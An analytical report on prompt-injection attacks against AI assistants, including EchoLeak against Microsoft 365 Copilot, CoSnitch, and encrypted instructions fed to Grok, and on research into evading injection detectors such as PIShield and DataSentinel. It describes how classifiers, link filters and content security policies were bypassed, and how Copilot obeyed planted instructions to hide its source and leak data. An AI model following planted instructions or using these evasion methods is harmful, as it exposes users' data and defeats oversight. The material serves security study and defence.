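EchoLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies were already using, whereas the BrowseSafe-Guard experiment used a sandbox with invented data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research group of the company Aim Security, attacked Copilot and showed that an outsider could email an employee and cause the assistant to pass internal data to the outsider's server. The group named the attack and published it on 11 June 2025. The main account is Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025).

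### How the email reached the model

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt of a language model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. An email from a stranger can enter the prompt the same way a colleague's report does.

Microsoft screened this material with a classifier for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its term for indirect prompt injections. Aim Labs got past it with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot. Nasr and colleagues' automated search later found much the same disguise, a routine office notice. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training data, since injections can appear in almost any topic, tone or language.

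The email also had to come up in Copilot's search. Many such search systems convert texts into lists of numbers and return the texts whose numbers are closest to the question's, so a short email on one subject would match few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a very long email with sections on different workplace subjects, such as leave and staff induction, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics.

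Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the attacker's email or follow a link. The attack works only if the victim asks Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the email.

### How the data got out

The email contained instructions for Copilot to write a web address that included the most sensitive information in its prompt. Opening such an address in a browser sends the information to the server's owner. Microsoft had two safeguards against this.

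The first defence removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown but missed a less common form. The victim still had to click the link, so Aim Labs had Copilot write an image in the same form, which the browser would load automatically.

The second safeguard was a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images for a page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many Microsoft services were, and Aim Labs found two that would fetch an outside address on request. The one in SharePoint worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The one in Teams required nothing from the victim. The browser contacted Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

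Copilot normally mentions the sources it uses, which could have alerted the victim. The email asked its "recipient" never to mention it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an outside case study, adds that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

After the classifier failed to block the attacker's instructions, later defenses failed to stop the data from leaking. If the link filter had worked, Copilot might still have followed the instructions in the email and misled the employee, but the data would not have leaked by this route.

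### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the vulnerability as "fully mitigated" but does not list the fixes made to each component. Reddy and Gujral give some detail, but they do not work for Microsoft and describe part of it as reported by others.

| Safeguard | How it failed | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|
| XPIA classifier | Missed instructions addressed to a human reader | None described |
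| Removal of outside links and images | Missed a less common Markdown form | Microsoft strips such links and images from incoming external content |
| Content security policy | Allowed a Teams service that fetched outside addresses | None described |
| References to sources | Copilot obeyed a request not to mention the email | None described |

Reddy and Gujral also mention new options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. The reported change to links applies to the email before Copilot reads it, but the failure Ravia describes was in the filter on Copilot's answers. Microsoft may have fixed both.

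Blocking any step the attack needs will stop it, so Microsoft's claim could be accurate even if the classifier would still pass the same email today. The repair is therefore not evidence that the classifier improved.

### Disclosure, severity and affected customers

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in April and finished fixing its servers in May. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs went public, and told customers they did not need to do anything.

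Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Neither score measures how often the attack works. According to the record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), both gave the highest rating for loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond the vulnerable component and allow limited changes to data, but the database's analysts judged that it could do neither.

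According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. In its advisory, Microsoft answers "No" when asked whether the vulnerability had been exploited. The advisory does not explain how Microsoft checked, which matters because the attack was designed to leave the victim unaware. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service that carried the data, so it was better placed than its customers to look for signs of an attack.

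Aim Labs presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind on a language model application. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair. Stealing data through a link was an old method, but Aim Labs made it work without a click in a major workplace product and bypassed several safeguards.

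### Why one success gives no success rate

EchoLeak is direct evidence that an attack can succeed end to end. The classifier ran at Microsoft's chosen threshold, the protected model had the tools Microsoft had given it, and the data reached an outside server. A laboratory test with a different threshold or a simulated agent cannot establish whether an attack would succeed against the deployed product.

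It does not show how often the attack would work. For an email that reaches the mailbox, the chance of success when the victim next uses Copilot is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where p₁ is the chance that the email passes the classifier, p₂ that Copilot retrieves it, p₃ that the model obeys, and p₄ that the data gets out. Each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The attack then works 13.5% of the time. With a much better classifier that passes only one such email in ten, it works 1.5% of the time. A researcher who made 200 independent attempts would still have a 95% chance of at least one success against the better classifier, and could publish the same demonstration.

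Ravia does not state how many emails Aim Labs sent, how many versions it tried or how often the final version worked. Even complete counts would not show how well the classifier itself performed, because an outsider sees only whether the whole attack succeeded.

It is also uncertain how much the email's wording mattered. Reddy and Gujral state that the classifier would have flagged a blunt command to Copilot, but neither they nor Ravia reports sending one. Comparing the two emails would have shown whether the attack got through because it addressed the human reader. Microsoft could run that test with the classifier on and off. The evasion rates that Hackett and colleagues measured for Azure Prompt Shield don't answer this question, because they come from other attack texts and it is unclear whether Copilot used the same model.

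### Ravia's proposed warning sign

Ravia argues that a detector should look for what he calls "LLM scope violations" rather than for instructions in general. The email was one because it came from outside the organisation but told the model to use information from elsewhere in its prompt. Aim Security built a product to detect these violations.

The idea addresses a weakness of classifiers that see only an email's text, since the sender's origin and the data the instructions refer to can reveal an attack that is not apparent from the wording. But genuine emails from outsiders often refer to information they do not contain, such as when a client asks for the latest figures. A useful detector would have to distinguish these emails from attacks, and Ravia gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate.

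### The Copilot password attack of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the security company Varonis published an attack in which Copilot read an email containing a password and sent the email's contents to an outside server. Varonis' primary report, *CoSnitch* (2026), names the target as Copilot Personal, and Kantra's *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (2026) also identifies it as the free consumer version. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) instead describes the target as Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise. Varonis had published a separate attack on the enterprise product in June, which Taler (2026) describes in *SearchLeak*.

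CoSnitch required the victim to click a link to Copilot's website. The link contained a prompt written by the attacker, and an undocumented setting made Copilot run it as soon as the page loaded. Varonis learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. The prompt told Copilot to search the victim's connected email account, put what it found into a web address and summarise the page at that address. Copilot sent out the data when it tried to fetch the page.

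Varonis does not mention a prompt injection detector. It notes that encoding the stolen data helps it avoid filters, but those filters look for passwords in outgoing requests rather than prompt injections. It also refers to unspecified "guardrails" that an earlier attack bypassed by asking Copilot twice. The demonstration is therefore evidence that the assistant carried out the attack, but not that the attack evaded a detector.

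A detector might not have flagged the prompt anyway, because a user may legitimately ask Copilot to find a password in their own email, and the prompt arrived as though the user had typed it. The clearest fault was that Copilot ran a prompt from a link without asking the user to confirm it, which can be fixed without a classifier that recognises malicious wording.

Varonis also demonstrated an indirect injection in which a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, and hidden text on the page caused it to store the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. Those instructions remained active in later conversations until the user deleted them. A detector that scanned retrieved pages could have caught the text, but Varonis does not establish whether Copilot had one.

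Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released its patches on 18 August 2026. Fame Systems mentions a quiet partial repair in February, which fits Kantra's description of the August release as the final fix. Notebookcheck reports a severity score of 8.8. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real victims.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

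Two days later, the security company Adversa AI published an attack on xAI's assistant Grok. Its report, *Zero-click Grok data theft* (Adversa AI, 2026), calls the method Cryptographic Context Injection. The attacker encrypts the malicious instructions and puts them on a web page with the key and a request to decrypt them. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the instructions with its built-in tool for running code and follows them.

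Earlier attacks used encodings such as base-64 or a simple cipher, which a language model can often read without help and a developer could have the detector decode before classification. Decrypting strongly encrypted text requires computation that detectors do not normally perform on the text they inspect. Adversa AI also argues that a model treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than text from a web page.

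In the demonstration, Grok put the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation in a web address and opened that address. The user saw no warning and did not have to approve anything.

The request to decrypt the instructions is readable on the page, and the instructions become readable once the code has run. Adversa AI suggests reviewing an unreadable block that comes with decryption instructions, but not blocking it automatically. It also reproduced the attack on a coding agent guarded by its own commercial product, which stopped the attack when the decrypted text appeared. A detector that scans tool responses could inspect the text at the same point. Adversa AI gives no detection or false positive rate for its product.

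The attack on Gemini was a jailbreak typed directly into the public chat. It produced instructions for an incendiary weapon, which Gemini normally withholds, and another version revealed Gemini's system prompt. It did not steal another user's data. Rony Utevsky, the researcher behind the attack, told The Register that the Grok version fails on Gemini because Gemini's code tool cannot reach outside websites. That limit applies whether or not a detector flags the text.

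Adversa AI describes bypassing "guardrails" in both products but does not name a prompt injection detector in either. It also does not report putting the same instructions on a page in plain text, so its results do not show whether the encryption was necessary. If Grok had rejected the plain version and followed the encrypted one, that would have suggested that encryption defeated some safeguard, though the safeguard could have been the model's own training. Adversa AI acknowledges that only testing would show whether weaker encodings also work on a given product.

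Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August and, according to Ars Technica, when its article appeared the next day. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* describes an earlier leak of users' messages that xAI declined to treat as having practical impact.

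Adversa AI did not report the jailbreak to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. But the attack's success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply by August. Adversa AI does not publish the rates and cannot tell whether Google changed a filter, the model or both.

### Hosted repairs and downloaded detectors

Microsoft could fix Copilot for every customer by changing its own servers, and the same is true of many later flaws in the service. For example, customers don't need to do anything about the flaw described in Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. This applies only to the parts of Copilot that Microsoft hosts. Customers do need to act on the iPhone app flaw described in *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*.

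Fixing every copy of a detector is harder when developers download it. When Meta released Prompt Guard 2, existing copies of the first version did not change. Each developer had to learn of the new model, install it and recheck its threshold. Developers who run a detector inside a larger package may not know which version they have, and an abandoned application may never receive the update.

A vendor can easily distribute a fix for a hosted system, but customers have to wait for the vendor to make it. Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak, and xAI had not stopped the attack on Grok after eleven weeks. Customers could do little in the meantime, and Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. A developer who runs an open detector can respond the day an attack appears by adding text normalisation or retraining the model, without waiting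 for Meta or Protect AI.

The vendor of a complete assistant can also intervene in more places than the developer of a standalone detector. Microsoft controlled Copilot's classifier, link filter, content security policy and the Teams service, so it could stop EchoLeak without retraining the classifier to detect the email. Meta can improve Prompt Guard but can't change the tools and permissions of every application that uses it.

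A fix to a hosted service is harder for outsiders to check than an update to a detector they can download. The public record for EchoLeak lists no version number for Copilot, and nobody outside Microsoft can run Copilot as it was in January 2025 to find out which safeguard changed.

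## Tests of whether text that passes a detector still controls the model

The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier and then controlled Copilot, but many other published attacks, including those of Hackett and colleagues, have been shown only to evade detectors. An evasion rate overstates the danger if the changes that hide an attack also stop the protected model from following its instructions.

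Researchers disagree about how often text that passes a detector still controls the model. The makers of one detector suspect that evading detection and controlling a model are conflicting aims, and that text able to control a model will therefore usually be detectable. Others have found text that does both.

### One objective for both aims

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, express the attacker's problem as a single quantity to minimise:

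L = E + αC

E is the evasion loss, which falls as the detector becomes more likely to label the text harmless. C is the control loss, which falls as the protected model becomes more likely to give the response the attacker wants. α sets how much weight the control loss receives. The published formula has a minus sign before the evasion loss, but the sign should be a plus if a lower loss means better evasion, as the accompanying explanation has it.

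The control loss is the cross-entropy of the attacker's chosen response:

C = −Σ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of that response, and p is the probability the protected model assigns to each token given the user's task, the planted text and the earlier tokens. For a two-token response, C is about 4.6 if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.1, and about 0.2 if it assigns each a probability of 0.9.

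The evasion loss depends on the detector. Jia and colleagues attacked Attention Tracker, which examines a language model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of the prompt. The detector flags data that shifts attention away from the user's instruction. It summarises this shift in a "focus score", which the researchers used as the evasion loss. They then used GCG, the gradient-based method, to replace tokens one at a time to reduce the combined loss. The attack requires white-box access to both the detector and the protected model.

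The tests used two benchmarks. OpenPromptInjection consists of seven text tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and MMLU-PI consists of multiple-choice questions. The ordinary attack in the table places a fixed separator between the legitimate data and the planted instruction. This separator is a passage that claims the user's task is finished. The adaptive attacks optimise the separator alone or together with other parts of the planted text.

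| Attack on Attention Tracker | Evasion rate, OpenPromptInjection | Evasion rate, MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 0% | 69% |
| Adaptive, separator only | 66% | 100% |
| Adaptive, separator and instruction | 96% | 100% |
| Adaptive, separator, instruction and injected data | 96% | 100% |

When the researchers optimised only the separator, every text that evaded the detector also produced the attacker's response. The end-to-end success rates were therefore 66% and 100%, though from only 50 and 25 cases. The OpenPromptInjection result is more informative because the detector had caught every ordinary attack there. On MMLU-PI, it missed 69% of ordinary attacks despite an AUC of 1.00, so much of its failure there came from a badly placed threshold.

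Optimising the instruction as well as the separator raised evasion to 96% on OpenPromptInjection. Jia and colleagues explain that replacing tokens left text that no longer seemed to contain a clear instruction. This kind of change is the most likely to weaken an attack, but their finding about whether the text still controls the model concerns the version that optimised only the separator.

Alibaba's small Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct model both ran the detector and served as the protected model. A model of that size is probably easy to control. But if evading the detector and controlling the model were incompatible, this setup should have shown it most clearly, because the attacker had to divert the model without disturbing the attention pattern that the detector measured in that same model.

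### PIShield and the case for a conflict

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for a detector that also uses a model's internal state. The detector runs the text through Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and takes the list of numbers that represents the last token at one layer of the network. A linear classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the text contains an instruction. On average, the detector missed 1.4% of static attacks and had a false positive rate of 0.5%.

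In the adaptive test, the attacker had white-box access and a joint loss much like the one above, with equal weights on the two terms. The attacker could rewrite the injected instruction over 100 rounds of GCG. On four benchmarks of short texts, with 100 samples each, only two of the 400 optimised texts evaded PIShield.

Zou and colleagues suggest that evading the detector and controlling the protected model "may be inherently contradictory" goals, because making text control the model also made it easier to detect. A plausible explanation is that a model must represent an instruction internally to follow it. If PIShield measures that representation, text that evades the detector may also fail as an instruction. However, Attention Tracker rests on a similar idea, and the joint attack evaded it while still controlling the model.

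The PIShield test also leaves open whether the search failed only to evade the detector or also failed to control the model, because Zou and colleagues give an evasion rate but no success rate on the protected model. Their explanation would fit if the detected texts controlled the model, but if they also failed to control it, the search was simply weak.

### Paraphrased jailbreaks against GuardrailAgent

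*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a jailbreak study, provides more direct evidence that disguise can weaken an attack. The defence it introduces first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and blocks close matches. An LLM judge then checks the rest against summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled the known jailbreaks closely enough to be blocked. Of the 1,440 prompts, 232 passed the comparison with known jailbreaks, 48 of those also passed the judge, and 20 (1.4% of the total) made the protected model produce the forbidden content.

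The original prompts did better, with 6.9% passing both stages and 4.9% succeeding. About 71% of those that passed therefore worked, compared with 42% of the paraphrased ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that making a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks may remove features that made it effective.

This shows that one kind of disguise weakened the attack, but the attacker was not trying to prevent that. The program received feedback only from the comparison with known jailbreaks, and it stopped once the comparison found no match. It received no feedback on whether a paraphrase had passed the judge or still worked on the protected model. A joint attack would have discarded the weakened paraphrases and kept searching. A real attacker could also send the original wording whenever that worked better.

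The researchers chose ChatGLM3-6B as the protected model partly because its own safety training was weak. A current model would probably refuse more of the prompts that got through. The result also applies only partly to prompt injection. A jailbreak needs a pretext to overcome a model's training against harmful requests, and a synonym may spoil that pretext. An injected request to forward a file, however, can be worded in many ordinary ways.

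### DataSentinel's own adaptive tests

The history of DataSentinel shows how much such results depend on the attack. This detector checks whether a language model can still return a secret key after reading a text. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) trained this model to be easier to divert, so that planted instructions would more reliably make it fail to return the key.

The researchers treated this training as a game. In each round, a program optimised attack texts to evade the current detector while still controlling the protected model. They then trained the detector's model to omit the key when it read those texts and to return it when it read clean ones. After three rounds, the detector caught nearly all of the static attacks in their tests and raised almost no false alarms.

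Liu and colleagues also tested it against new adaptive attacks. The attacker had white-box access but did not know the key, so the attack used 50 rounds of GCG to optimise each text against randomly chosen substitute keys. The attacker's task was always sentiment analysis (judging whether a passage is positive or negative). The evasion rate was between 0% and 6% when the user requested any of six other tasks.

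Without a detector, the attack texts had average success scores of 0.75 to 0.88 on those six tasks against the protected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The search had found texts that could control the model but not evade the detector, as one would expect if the two aims conflicted.

The exception was sentiment analysis, where the evasion rate was 87%. When the attacker wants the same kind of task done as the user, the attacker needs no instruction, only words that mislead the model's judgement. Liu and colleagues regard this as a separate problem, the adversarial example, which researchers had long found hard to detect. The distinction matters less to a victim, because text without a command can still cause harm. The false invoice that Ma and colleagues' program planted also contained no command, and the banking agent still paid the attacker.

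### The reinforcement-learning attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked DataSentinel with reinforcement learning instead of GCG, which swaps individual tokens. They trained a language model to write whole passages of fluent text to place before the data, scoring each passage and updating the model's weights to make high-scoring passages more likely.

They asked the protected model to do one of two tasks, sentiment analysis or spam detection, while the attacker tried to make it do the other. The attack bypassed the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without a defence. Liu and colleagues had tested the case where spam detection was the user's task and sentiment analysis was the attacker's, and found an evasion rate of 1%.

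The successful text that Nasr and colleagues publish redefines the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. It presents the attacker's question as the real purpose of the work and the user's question as one consideration in answering it. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that passing a detector generally conflicts with controlling the model. However, both tasks are short classification tasks, which are easier to blend than tasks such as summarising a page and sending an email.

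*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) reports another attack on the same design. Its method, DataFlip, gets the detector's model to return the secret key, which the attacker does not know in advance. This worked 94% of the time on average. The detection rate fell below 13% for almost every task, and to 1.5% for hate-speech detection. The exception was summarisation, the task used in the detector's training, where the rate fell only to 53.5%.

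Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks with the same goal as DataFlip, and DataSentinel caught both every time. DataFlip was evidently more effective. The extra training made the detector up to 88% worse against DataFlip than the base model. The design may explain this, since a model trained to follow planted instructions more readily could also be more likely to follow one that tells it to return the key.

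Later tests also did not reproduce DataSentinel's low false positive rate. Zou and colleagues ran it on harmless texts from two collections of long documents, and it flagged all of them.

### Why a failed search does not establish a conflict

A successful attack proves that some text can both pass the detector and control the model, while a failed attack shows only that a particular program did not find such text within its search budget. Such text can exist even if most changes that help with one aim hurt the other, and the search may have to go through many texts that do poorly before it finds one that does both.

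GCG is especially likely to miss such solutions. It uses gradients to estimate how replacing a token would change the loss, but these estimates are often wrong because a small change of wording can abruptly alter a language model's behaviour. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work directly with text. Liu and colleagues also allowed only 50 rounds and Zou and colleagues only 100, while the standard version of GCG takes 500.

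The choice of target also made the PIShield search harder. Zou and colleagues first asked the protected model to carry out the injected instruction on its own, then optimised the attack to make the model reproduce that response. A real attacker usually cares about the effect, such as a sent email, and would accept any wording that led to it.

To test whether evading the detector conflicts with controlling the model, researchers could run the same search three times: for evasion alone, for control alone, and for both. If the search failed at evasion alone, a conflict wouldn't be needed to explain why it also failed at both. If it achieved each aim separately but not both together, a conflict would be more plausible, though a better search might still achieve both.

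MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, detects injections by checking whether they control the model. It runs the protected model twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the model makes the same tool call both times, MELON attributes the call to planted text. It will therefore always catch an injection that always controls the model.

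The automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B even without being told about the defence, because some injections happened to work only in the normal run. When the researchers described MELON to the search program, it began writing injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. An injection that fails in the other run is still useful to an attacker, who needs to control the model only while it is doing the user's task.

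Crude adaptation can still weaken an attack. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train the protected model to ignore planted instructions, use markers to separate instructions from data. Jia and colleagues adapted a handwritten attack to imitate those markers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct without either defence, the attack's average success score fell from 0.52 to 0.31 on OpenPromptInjection and from 0.46 to 0.24 on MMLU-PI after the adaptation, possibly because the imitation markers roughly doubled the attack's length. The GCG versions of the attack scored 1.00 on the same model with or without the markers.

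### From evasion rates to end-to-end success

The share of evading texts that also control the model varies too widely for any general correction to convert an evasion rate into an end-to-end success rate. Liu and colleagues report the largest gap between the two rates. They used models trained with StruQ or SecAlign as both the detector, without DataSentinel's extra training, and the protected model. The detector flags a text if the model fails to return a secret key when given that text. Because these models resist planted instructions, they kept returning the key, and the detector missed nearly every attack. The same resistance then prevented most of those attacks from working on the protected model.

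| Test | Passed the detector | Of those, achieved the attacker's aim | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, secret-key check with StruQ | 99% | 5% | About 5% |
| Liu and colleagues, secret-key check with SecAlign | 95% | 4% | About 4% |
| Chang and colleagues, paraphrased jailbreaks | 3.3% | About 42% | 1.4% |
| Chang and colleagues, original jailbreaks | 6.9% | About 71% | 4.9% |
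| Jia and colleagues, separator attack on OpenPromptInjection | 66% | 100% | 66% |

Attacks that evaded detection 99% of the time in the StruQ test were less dangerous than attacks that evaded Attention Tracker 66% of the time. The last column omits some harm from the StruQ and SecAlign attacks. Even when the models did not carry out the attacker's task, their accuracy on the user's task fell by 20 percentage points. The AgentDojo searches, which also required the agent to act, confirm that high end-to-end success rates are possible with larger models and commercial detectors.

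None of the tests in the table measures how often a current model follows text with accented, spaced-out or invisible characters. That rate is needed to interpret the character attacks of Hackett and colleagues. At the first Prompt Guard's average evasion rate of about 70%, attacks would succeed end to end about 63% of the time if a model obeyed 90% of the texts that got through, but only 3.5% of the time if it obeyed 5%. An attacker would also choose whichever technique passed the detector and remained easiest for the model to read, rather than an average one.

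In tests by Chang and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard flagged none of the jailbreaks written in base-64. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked the model's replies as well as the prompts, also flagged none, although it caught 55% of the jailbreaks in a well-known role-play format. If the model had decoded the base-64 prompts and written harmful answers in plain language, the service should have flagged some of those answers. The base-64 jailbreaks may therefore have done little harm despite their 100% evasion rate. However, the model could also have encoded its replies, and a more capable model would be better at decoding the requests.
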